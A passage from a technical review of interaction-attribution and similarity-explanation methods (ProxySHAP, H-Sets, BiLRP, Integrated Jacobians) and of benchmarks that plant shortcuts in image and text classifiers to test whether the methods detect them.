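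The trees may not match the classifier perfectly. Because the index is linear, the remaining error is the index of the difference between the two:

$$I(v) = I(\hat v) + I(v - \hat v),$$

where $v$ is the classifier's set function and $\hat v$ is the trees'. ProxySHAP can estimate the last term with the same method as SHAP-IQ, using the outputs it already has. This bias correction makes the result exact once the sample includes every subset.

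The correction can also make the scores worse, because its random error grows with the number of features $n$ and the size $k$ of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is far larger than $n^{k-1}$. For medium-sized problems, that meant more than 10,000 calls. In a test with 60 to 72 features on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, the correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

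Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX with few model calls and lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ with many, often by orders of magnitude. Some of the classifiers were made of decision trees, which may favour a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, but its error was also lower on language and image models. It worked with more than 1,000 features, but a photograph has far more pixels than that, so an auditor would have to group the pixels into regions first.

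Without the correction, two features that never occur on the same path through a tree get an interaction of exactly zero. An auditor should not take this zero as evidence that an expected interaction is missing, because the trees may have failed to learn it.

### How H-Sets builds its groups

Archipelago and the estimators need segments before they can start. *H-Sets*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, instead builds its groups from individual pixels. It grew out of *Hessian Sets*, a work in progress with first results on Imagenette, a small image dataset. The method has five steps:

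1. Divide the picture into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts.
2. In a segment, choose the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score as the seed.
3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian at the input.
4. Add every pixel whose entry in that row exceeds the threshold, normally 0.5. Repeat from the added pixels until no more qualify or the set reaches its limit of 2,000 input numbers, or 3,000 for bird photographs.
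5. Start again in another segment until there are five sets, then score each set.

The published description is unclear about what the segments do. According to the text, they make pixels merge "preferentially within the same region", but in the printed algorithm they only determine where the seeds are, and a set can grow across a segment boundary.

Some of the tested networks use ReLU, so *H-Sets* has to smooth them. It rejects SoftPlus as too noisy, without giving measurements to support this, and uses the following function instead:

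$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z < 0,\\[8pt] \dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

The paper introduces $h$ as a replacement for ReLU, but $h$ never exceeds 1, so it can only be meant to replace ReLU's slope. Because $h$ jumps from 1 down to 0 at $z = 0$, it rises by 1 on each side of the jump, whereas ReLU's slope rises by 1 in total. Software that differentiates the two pieces separately misses the jump and counts ReLU's bend twice.

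The bend is also very narrow. At $\tau = 0.001$, the value the paper uses to plot the function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has a mixed second derivative of only 0.001 at (1, 1), although the four-term difference is 1. This derivative exceeds 0.5 only if $z$ is within about 0.12 of zero. *H-Sets* would therefore link a tag and an outline that interact through this unit only if the input were close to the unit's switching point.

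### Negative interactions

The threshold keeps only large positive entries, so *H-Sets* discards every negative interaction, however strong. In the horse classifier where either cue is enough, the mixed derivative with respect to the tag and the outline is −1. The method would not link the two cues, even though this kind of shortcut is the easiest to overlook in accuracy tests.

Two features can have a negative entry without being redundant. The earlier classifier, $(1-b)c$, needs both an outline and a black mark, but its mixed derivative is also −1 because the horse score rises as the mark's brightness $b$ falls. Unlike Integrated Hessians, *H-Sets* does not multiply its entries by the differences from the baseline, so whether it detects a pair can depend on whether the cue is dark or bright.

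Comparing the absolute value with the threshold would keep both kinds of pair. The auditor could then use the four-term difference to check whether the features are redundant. Without this change, the tag might still appear on the heatmap, because its pixels can interact positively with each other and form their own set. But the auditor would lose the connection between the tag and the horse.

### Is the set score a dividend?

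*H-Sets* describes its set score as an estimate of the set's dividend. A dividend subtracts the contributions of smaller subsets, but the printed formula only adds:

$$a(G) = \sum_{T}\int_0^1 \Big|\nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\cdot \hat d_T\Big|\,d\alpha .$$

The sum runs over random subsets $T$ of $G$, typically 50 to 100. The vector $\hat d_T$ is the direction from the baseline to the input for the features in $T$, scaled to length 1. Each term measures how strongly the output responds, on average, when those features change together.

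The additive classifier $s + c$ and the joint classifier $2sc$ show the difference. For a tagged horse, the pair's dividend is 0 in the additive classifier and 2 in the joint one. The formula gives both classifiers 1 for the tag, 1 for the outline and 1.41 for the two together. If the sum includes each of these subsets once, both classifiers score 3.41. Adding the missing minus signs would not solve the problem, because both would then score −0.59.

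The score of 3.41 is also larger than the change in output, which is 2, although *H-Sets* claims that its scores never add up to more than that change. Because of the absolute value, a set that counts against "horse" can score as highly as one that counts towards it. The printed algorithm leaves the absolute value out. Either way, an auditor should read the score as a rough measure of a set's influence, because only the step that built the set provides evidence of interaction.

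### Faithfulness tests and the planted patch

*H-Sets* tests its heatmaps with ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with plausible values and measures how much the classifier's performance falls. A larger fall means the heatmap highlighted pixels the classifier relied on. The tests used 1,000 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and from CUB, a set of bird photographs. The main comparison included Integrated Gradients, Archipelago, two methods that optimise changes to the input, and MoXI, which builds up a picture patch by patch. An appendix adds DeepLift, a single-feature method.

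| Dataset and network | *H-Sets* | Best method in the main comparison | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.32 (MoXI) | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.26 | 0.23 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.38 | 0.35 (MoXI) | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.33 (MoXI) | 0.35 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.65 | 0.61 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.57 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.63 | 0.61 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.44 |
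| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.65 | 0.60 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.58 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.60 | 0.59 (MoXI) | 0.45 |

*H-Sets* had the best result in all eight rows of the main comparison, by 0.01 to 0.05, but DeepLift did clearly better on two of the ImageNet networks. A second measure, the correlation between the scores and the effect of removing random pixels, was close to zero for most methods. The paper says that *H-Sets* consistently did best on this measure, but it was behind Archipelago on DenseNet121 for both datasets. *H-Sets* also took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet picture, while Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second.

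These tests measure whether the highlighted pixels matter, not whether they interact. On one ImageNet network, the ROAD result stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8, so it barely depended on which pairs counted as interactions.

The paper's only test with a planted shortcut uses DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an added patch that correlates with the correct digit. The researchers trained a classifier on these images to check that SAM does not force the heatmap onto the digit, the obvious object, when the classifier relies on the patch. The published heatmap highlights the patch, and the researchers conclude that *H-Sets* can locate a shortcut that has no meaning to people.

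This is encouraging but weak evidence. The paper shows the result in a single figure and doesn't report how often the method found the patch. It doesn't include a control model trained on digits without the correlation, or measure how much the classifier relied on the patch. The test also doesn't show that second derivatives were necessary. The paper attributes the success to them and says that the scores come strictly from them, but the set scores use first derivatives, and Integrated Gradients, which chooses the seeds, might have found the patch by itself. A compact patch is also an easy case for a method that looks for regions.

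### Shortcuts that grouping can hide

Some shortcuts have no clear location. A camera might give every picture a slight colour tint, and the classifier might learn to recognise the camera. Suppose it answers "horse" if at least half of a picture's 50 segments have the tint. Removing one or two segments from the full picture leaves at least 48 with the tint, and adding one or two to the baseline gives at most two, so neither changes the answer. ArchDetect therefore gives every pair a score of zero, and ArchAttribute gives every segment zero, although the tint alone determines the answer.

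The Shapley interaction index is also zero for every pair here, because the cases where two segments complement each other exactly cancel those where they are redundant. Each segment's Shapley value is 1/50, so a heatmap would show an even, faint colour. Archipelago's scores add up to 0 while the output rises by 1, and this completeness gap is the best warning the method provides.

*H-Sets* has a different difficulty with the tint. Its five sets can hold at most 10,000 of the 150,528 input numbers, or 6.6%, so a cue that covers the whole picture cannot fit. The heatmap would show a few patches that look like separate causes.

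Misplaced segment boundaries can be more misleading. If a tag overlaps the horse and both fall in one segment, switching off that segment removes the shortcut and the core feature together. Their interaction becomes part of the segment's main effect, and the auditor sees the horse highlighted, as they would hope. If the tag instead lies half on grass and half on a fence, and the classifier responds only to the whole tag, the grass and fence segments show a strong interaction. The auditor might conclude that the classifier recognises the scenery of riding competitions.

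*H-Sets* reports that SAM's masks improve its results partly by avoiding "spurious context such as background textures". This is a benefit only if the classifier ignores the background. In the printed algorithm, a set can start only inside a mask, and each mask gets at most one seed. A textured background without a mask could therefore never start a set, and a small tag could fail to start one if the same segment contains a brighter pixel.

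An auditor can reduce these risks by repeating the analysis with different divisions of the picture, such as a grid, the same grid shifted by half a square, and no segmentation. A cue that appears under only one division needs further checking. If the auditor suspects a tint, they can treat the tint of the whole picture as one feature and everything else as another, then correct the colour everywhere and compute the four-term difference.

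## Pairwise relevance in similarity models

Many developers now build classifiers on a large network already trained on pictures without class labels, rather than training from scratch. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and the developers train a small classifier on those lists. If the network represents a photographer's tag strongly and the horse only faintly, every classifier built on it can use the tag more easily than the horse.

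An auditor can look for such a shortcut before anyone trains a classifier, by finding out why the network treats two pictures as similar. A common measure of similarity is the dot product of their representations. If $\phi(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$ and has $h$ entries, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x').$$

Some classifiers also use similarities directly. A linear support vector machine, for example, scores a new picture by computing a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures, plus a constant (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*). If two X-rays are similar because both carry the same printed text, that text affects the classifier's score.

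### Why similarity comes in pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, begin with a linear representation, $\phi(x) = Wx$. If $w_i$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to feature $i$, the similarity is

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{i,\,i'} (w_i \cdot w_{i'})\, x_i\, x'_{i'} .$$

Every term in the similarity contains one feature from each picture, so with a baseline of zero, all main effects are zero and the similarity consists entirely of interactions between the two pictures.

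A heatmap for one of the pictures adds up all the pairs that include a given feature, so it doesn't show what that feature matched. The table shows two invented representations of a tag $s$ and a horse's outline $c$, with scores for two pictures that each contain both features.

| | Separate entries | Merged entry |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | $(s,\ c)$ | $(s + c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Similarity of two tagged horses | 2 | 2 |
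| Heatmap of either picture (tag, outline) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tag with tag | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outline with outline | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tag with outline | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outline with tag | 0 | 0.5 |
| Similarity of an untagged horse and a tagged car | 0 | 0.5 |

The heatmaps are identical, but the merged representation treats a tag as if it were a horse. Only the pair scores reveal this.

### From second derivatives to BiLRP

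Deep networks are not linear, but a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that neurons add to their inputs) has a useful property. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the representation by the same number. Eberle and colleagues use this to show that the similarity splits exactly into the scores

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}} = \sum_{m=1}^{h}\left(x_i\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)\left(x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}\right).$$

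This method is called Hessian × Product. Because the two features belong to different inputs, the second derivative is a sum of products of first derivatives. Flat ReLU regions therefore do not make the scores zero, and software can compute them without taking second derivatives or smoothing.

Eberle and colleagues write that Integrated Hessians reduces to Hessian × Product for these models, but the two methods' scores differ in size. With a black baseline, Integrated Hessians would give each of a pair's two off-diagonal entries a quarter of the Hessian × Product score and leave half of the similarity on the diagonal, as it does for $x_1x_2$.

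Hessian × Product still depends on slopes, which are noisy in deep networks. BiLRP, the method that Eberle and colleagues propose, replaces them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a heatmap method from 2015. LRP starts with a neuron's output and works backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, according to how much each contributed:

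$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{l} a_{l}\,\rho(w_{lk})}\,R_k, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma\max(0, w).$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer. The parameter $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of +3 and −2 and outputs 1. With $\gamma = 0$, its inputs get relevances of 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they get 1.8 and −0.8, so the opposing scores are smaller in magnitude but still sum to 1.

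BiLRP has four steps:

1. Compute the representations of both pictures.
2. For each of the $h$ entries, run LRP backwards from that entry alone, once for each picture. This takes $2h$ backward passes and gives two heatmaps per entry.
3. For each entry, multiply the relevance of every pixel in the first picture by the relevance of every pixel in the second.
4. Add up the resulting $h$ tables.

If $R_{im}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ for entry $m$, the result is

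$$\mathrm{BiLRP}_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im}(x)\,R_{i'm}(x').$$

In a ReLU network without biases, each heatmap adds up to the value of its entry, so the whole table adds up to the similarity. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP gives the same scores as Hessian × Product.

### What BiLRP assumes

BiLRP requires the network to process the two inputs separately and then compare them with a dot product. Its propagation rules also assume that the relevance of a pair of neurons is the product of their outputs times a factor that stays roughly constant nearby. The scores depend on $\gamma$, which the user has to choose. Biases absorb some of the relevance, so in most real networks the scores in the table do not add up exactly to the similarity.

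The method also scores only pairs with one feature in each picture. If an entry of the representation responds only when a tag and an outline occur together in one picture, the method doesn't give that interaction a separate score.

*Integrated Jacobians*, introduced by Möller and colleagues, is a close alternative. As *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains, both methods multiply two tables of relevances, but Integrated Jacobians builds its tables by averaging slopes between a baseline and the input. With baselines $b$ and $b'$, its scores add up to

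$$y(x, x') - y(x, b') - y(b, x') + y(b, b').$$

This is the four-term difference, with each whole picture treated as one feature. The inputs can also be of different kinds. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the method with CLIP to score how well each word of a text matches each patch of a picture.

BiLRP's computation time grows with the length of the representation. Eberle and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image network whose last feature layer has 8,192 outputs for a 128 by 128 pixel image. They used a random projection to compress these to 100 numbers, which reduced the backward passes from 16,384 to 200. They then grouped the pixels into 8 by 8 blocks, which still left 65,536 pairs of blocks.

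### Tests with known matches

To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network reproduced the count almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should link the matching digits. Hessian × Product recovered most of the pattern but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ reduced these and agreed best with the true matches.

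They also used BiLRP to predict how well VGG-16's layers would work for a new task. In the last feature layer, the similarity of two faces came mainly from the eyes or the nose, while a middle layer used more of the face. The researchers suspected that the last layer had lost too much detail. They trained classifiers to recognise 605 people and got 62% accuracy with the middle layer and 19% with the last.

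VGG-16 gave a high similarity to pairs of historical astronomical drawings in which one was a rotated version of the other. BiLRP traced most of the similarity to parts that had not rotated, at the centre or the border, so the high score did not mainly reflect recognition of the rotated pattern.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) ran a similar test on text. They trained BERT to count matching nouns in two sentences. On new sentences, the rank correlation between its predictions and the correct counts was 0.89. They measured how closely each method's pair scores agreed with the true noun matches, where 1 is perfect agreement. BiLRP scored 0.81, a direct comparison of the word embeddings scored 0.67, and Hessian × Product scored 0.62. Some of BiLRP's shortfall may come from BERT's own errors, which a faithful explanation should also reflect.

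Language models need extra propagation rules. Vasileiou and Eberle treat the attention weights between words as constants during the backward pass. A word that affects the similarity only by changing those weights therefore receives no relevance. With 768 entries, processing one pair of sentences took about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

They also explained 1,379 ordinary sentence pairs and added up the interaction scores by part of speech. When BERT averaged its word embeddings without training on similarity, the strongest positive interaction was between the end-of-sentence markers. Every sentence has one, so a match between them carries no information about meaning. The interaction was much weaker in SBERT, a version trained to judge similarity. SBERT's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for BERT. Training may have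 reduced the reliance on these markers, but the comparison does not show how much they contributed to BERT's errors.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in four widely available image models (*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

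All four models use the standard ResNet-50 design, but they learned in different ways. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different crops and colours.

For the medical test, the researchers combined chest X-rays from two sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one hospital. A public GitHub collection supplied 342 with COVID-19 and 193 without, from many places. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy on new patients was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes.

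Accuracy differed greatly between the sources, which the average did not show. The classifier was right on all 45 NIH X-rays in the test set, but its accuracy on the GitHub X-rays was 75.2%. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub X-rays (40%) from patients who did not have it. With so few X-rays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

In PubMedCLIP, BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to text-like annotations on both images rather than to the lungs. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, attributes this reliance on text to CLIP, the model from which PubMedCLIP was made.

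The annotations could explain the false alarms. NIH X-rays have similar marks in the upper right corner, and heatmaps showed that the classifier treated these as evidence against COVID-19. GitHub X-rays without COVID-19 have different marks. But the two sources also differ in other ways, and the study does not include a test with the annotations erased, so the evidence that they caused the errors is incomplete.

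The researchers tested the other three models, and a ResNet-50 trained with labels, on photographs from ImageNet. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP attributed the similarity of two garbage trucks in CLIP's representation to a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. For photographs of people holding fish, all three models matched the people rather than the fish, and CLIP focused on faces.

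The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers built on each model.

| | CLIP | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, original pictures | 85.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Trucks, logo added to every picture | 80.5 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Fish, original pictures | 86.5 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| Fish, only pictures with people | 83.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
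| Fish, only pictures without people | 82.5 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |

The truck result is strong evidence because the researchers changed only the logo. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while the other models lost at most 0.6. On the pictures with an added logo, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks mislabelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for each of the other models.

The fish result is harder to interpret. The researchers reweighted the classes in the pictures with people so that a person's presence would no longer help predict the kind of fish. Accuracy on all the pictures should lie between the accuracies on those with people and those without, but for every model it is higher than both. The reweighting must therefore account for some of the drop in accuracy on the pictures with people. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without.

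People were especially common in six of the fish classes. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified the pictures with people, they predicted one of those six classes more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the model trained with labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. Text and faces help CLIP match pictures to captions, while a person in the middle of a picture usually remains after cropping, which helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins. This is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

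The study also found that detectors of manufacturing defects relied on fine image noise, but it used a different explanation method for those.

### Repairing the representation

The researchers tried to repair CLIP itself rather than each classifier built on it. In an early layer, they removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. They then measured accuracy on trucks again.

| Feature maps removed | Original pictures | Logo added |
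|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps eliminated almost all the damage from the logo, but removing 20 lowered accuracy on both sets. The researchers tested this repair only on CLIP and trucks. In some tasks, such as reading road signs, text is a core feature, and the same repair could make a classifier worse.

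### Pairs, heatmaps and human judgement

Ordinary LRP heatmaps of the finished classifiers highlighted the same annotations, logos and people, so the study doesn't show that pair scores were necessary to find these shortcuts. BiLRP's practical advantage was that it needed no classifier or task-specific labels, so an auditor could use it on a representation before release.

The pairs did add some detail. In the model trained with labels, BiLRP matched the wheels of one truck to the roof of another, a match that resembles the merged representation in the first table. A heatmap would have highlighted both parts without showing that the model confused them.

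Later work also supports the pairwise view. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) cites user studies that found people needed pairwise displays to understand models that combine pictures and text. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* tested models like CLIP on pictures containing several objects, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop. Pair scores linked each word to the right object in cases where single-feature scores did not. But these tests concern correct matches rather than shortcuts.

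The study by Kauffmann and colleagues relied heavily on people, who looked at selected pairs of pictures and recognised that a logo or a caption had nothing to do with the task. The 400 truck pictures in the test set alone form 79,800 pairs, and the study does not report in how many of them the logo or other text dominated. Clustering the explanations, as in the earlier work on heatmaps, could help an auditor choose which pairs to inspect.

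A simpler check is to look at which images a model rates as most similar. *CytoNet* (2025) did this with a SimCLR model trained on microscope images of the human brain. For four randomly chosen images, the closest matches had similar tissue structure and blood vessels but often came from different brain areas, which suggests a shortcut. This check takes much less computation than BiLRP, but a person has to work out what the matching images have in common.

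*From What to How* (2025) automates more of the search. It scores how much internal components of CLIP contribute to a prediction, compares the meaning of those components with concepts expected for the task, and flags unusual reliance. Someone still has to specify the expected concepts for each task.

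## Tests with planted and unknown shortcuts

The horse tags show that heatmaps can find a shortcut, but not how often they miss one, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real classifier. Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. A sound test has four steps:

1. Add a cue to the training data so that it predicts the label.
2. Verify that the trained model uses the cue.
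3. Apply the detection method and check whether it finds the cue.
4. Apply the same method to a clean model, trained without the shortcut, and count the false alarms.

### Verifying that the model uses the cue

The second step is necessary because a network can ignore a planted cue or use it only partly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. When half the training birds in each class had the wrong background, the network recognised 84% of waterbirds on land. The figure fell to 46% when 5% had the wrong background, and to 22% when none did. The last network had still learned something about birds, since one that used only the background would have got every waterbird on land wrong.

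In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure a model's reliance on a cue by adding the cue to pictures that lack it and that the model does not assign to the cue's class. Their spurious score is the share of these pictures that the model then assigns to that class. They count a model as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as clean if it is below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested.

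A model can rely on a cue to different degrees, so a test can also vary how common the cue is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does this with a coloured square in the corner of dog pictures, at 17 rates from 0% to 100%. As the rate rose, more of the highest-scoring pixels in ship pictures with the same square fell inside the square. The model trained at the 0% rate is the control.

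Real examples can provide a first check for a cue that nobody planted. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, selects the training texts that contain a cue but do not have the label associated with it. It then tests whether the model predicts that label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. A higher rate could still come from something else the texts have in common, so *UNMASK* uses the result only to decide which cues to test with edited texts. The check doesn't work for a cue that always appears with its label, because there are no such texts to select.

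### Shortcuts made of one or two words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of shortcut in text classifiers:

- **Single token:** one made-up word gives label 0 and another gives label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same words determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both label words appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

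The researchers used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For each shortcut, they copied some of the texts, inserted made-up words at random places and set the labels according to the shortcut's rule, which made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted one of the words alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single word would not be informative about the label.

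To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers made test sets in which every text contained it. Models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7% on these sets, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The shortcut models also did almost as well as the others on ordinary texts, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the shortcut.

The researchers then ranked the words of each text with four single-feature methods. Precision is the share of the shortcut's words that appear in the top one position for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. "Gradient size" is the magnitude of a word's vector of slopes, ignoring their signs. LIME repeatedly masks random words and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. The LSTM is an older type of network that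 processes a text word by word.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
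| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Three methods were perfect on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts, but their results differed on the two-word shortcuts. Gradient × input did best on ordered pairs and much worse than the other two on tokens in context. Gradient size, the simplest method, was the best for BERT and the worst for the LSTM.

Small implementation choices affected the results as much as the choice of attribution method. Averaging the components of a word's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length reduced precision on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4 for BERT. For ordered pairs in short film reviews, Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with BERT's mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with the padding token.

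The two-word shortcuts are interactions. A classifier that has learned the token-in-context rule behaves like the horse classifier that needs both the tag and the outline, because neither word has an effect without the other. In an ordered pair, the two words together raise or lower the logit for label 1 depending on their order, so the interaction can have either sign. Its signed average over many texts would be close to zero, as in the XOR example.

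Bastings and colleagues tested only single-feature methods, and they suggest studying interaction methods in future work. A precision of 1 on a two-word shortcut means that the method ranks both words at the top, but the ranking doesn't show whether the model uses them separately or together. A precision of 0.5 may mean that the method finds one word and misses the other. An auditor who then tested the found word on its own would see no effect and might dismiss it.

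The protocol also has no test for false alarms. The researchers trained clean models but used them only to verify learning, so a method that always highlighted strange words would have scored well.

### Interaction methods on known grammars

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* tests interaction methods on legitimate rules rather than shortcuts. Small networks learned to distinguish well-formed strings of symbols from strings with one error. They reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, so they had probably learned the rules. A faithful method should therefore give its highest scores to the pairs of symbols that a rule connects.

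In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. The measure of success is the average rank of the correct pair, from 0 for last to 1 for first. Random scores would give about 0.5.

With zeros as the baseline, no method scored perfectly. Integrated Hessians reached 0.81 and Archipelago 0.30. With samples of well-formed strings as baselines, Integrated Hessians rose to 1.00 and Archipelago fell to 0.24. With faulty strings, Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31 and Archipelago reached 1.00.

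The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor were perfect with both kinds of sample, which may be because the pair stands out in both cases. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and the input starts with "aa". If the baseline starts with "bb", replacing one symbol breaks the rule and replacing both restores it, so the four-term difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. If the baseline starts with "bc", replacing both also breaks it, so the difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

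The second language consists of nested round and square brackets, and each correct pair is an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. The table gives the average rank for three ways of replacing a missing bracket. Group ablation here means removing both brackets of a pair.

| Method | Zeros | Other type of bracket | Conditional draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
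| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | not tested |

Again, whether most methods worked depended on the baseline. The best baseline swapped round and square brackets, but the researchers could choose it only because they knew the grammar. The paper concludes that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions. That is fair for Archipelago on brackets, but each of the two methods was perfect on the simpler language with one of the baselines.

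The good results for conditional draws may also be misleading, because such draws can create an interaction from a correlation in the data, as they did for the tag-only horse classifier. In these tests the networks had learned the structure of the data perfectly, so a method that detected the data's structure instead of the network's would have produced equally good results.

The researchers next tested RoBERTa, a larger language model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked how strongly each word interacted with the word it depends on grammatically. Zeros, which had done badly on brackets, gave some of the best results here, including 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index. Integrated Hessians reached only 0.58. This time nobody knew which interactions the model used, so a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the model didn't rely on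 these grammatical dependencies.

The main danger for an auditor is a false alarm about a missing interaction. The network that checked the first two symbols had learned exactly the right combination, but Integrated Hessians with faulty strings as baselines would have made the interaction seem missing.

### Actor names in film reviews

The made-up words in the 2021 test predicted the label perfectly, which real shortcuts rarely do. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a subtler cue in the film reviews they used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a classifier. They put one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, and these names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews.

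The "good" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%, and the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review in which the actor's name contradicted the sentiment. When a name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, it still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

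The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. These heads detected the name and pushed the output towards a label before the model had processed the whole review. The researchers used this finding to build a detection method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which selects the heads that shift the output most towards one label. For each word, HTA multiplies a head's attention to that word by how strongly the word would push the head's output towards a label, then adds up the results.

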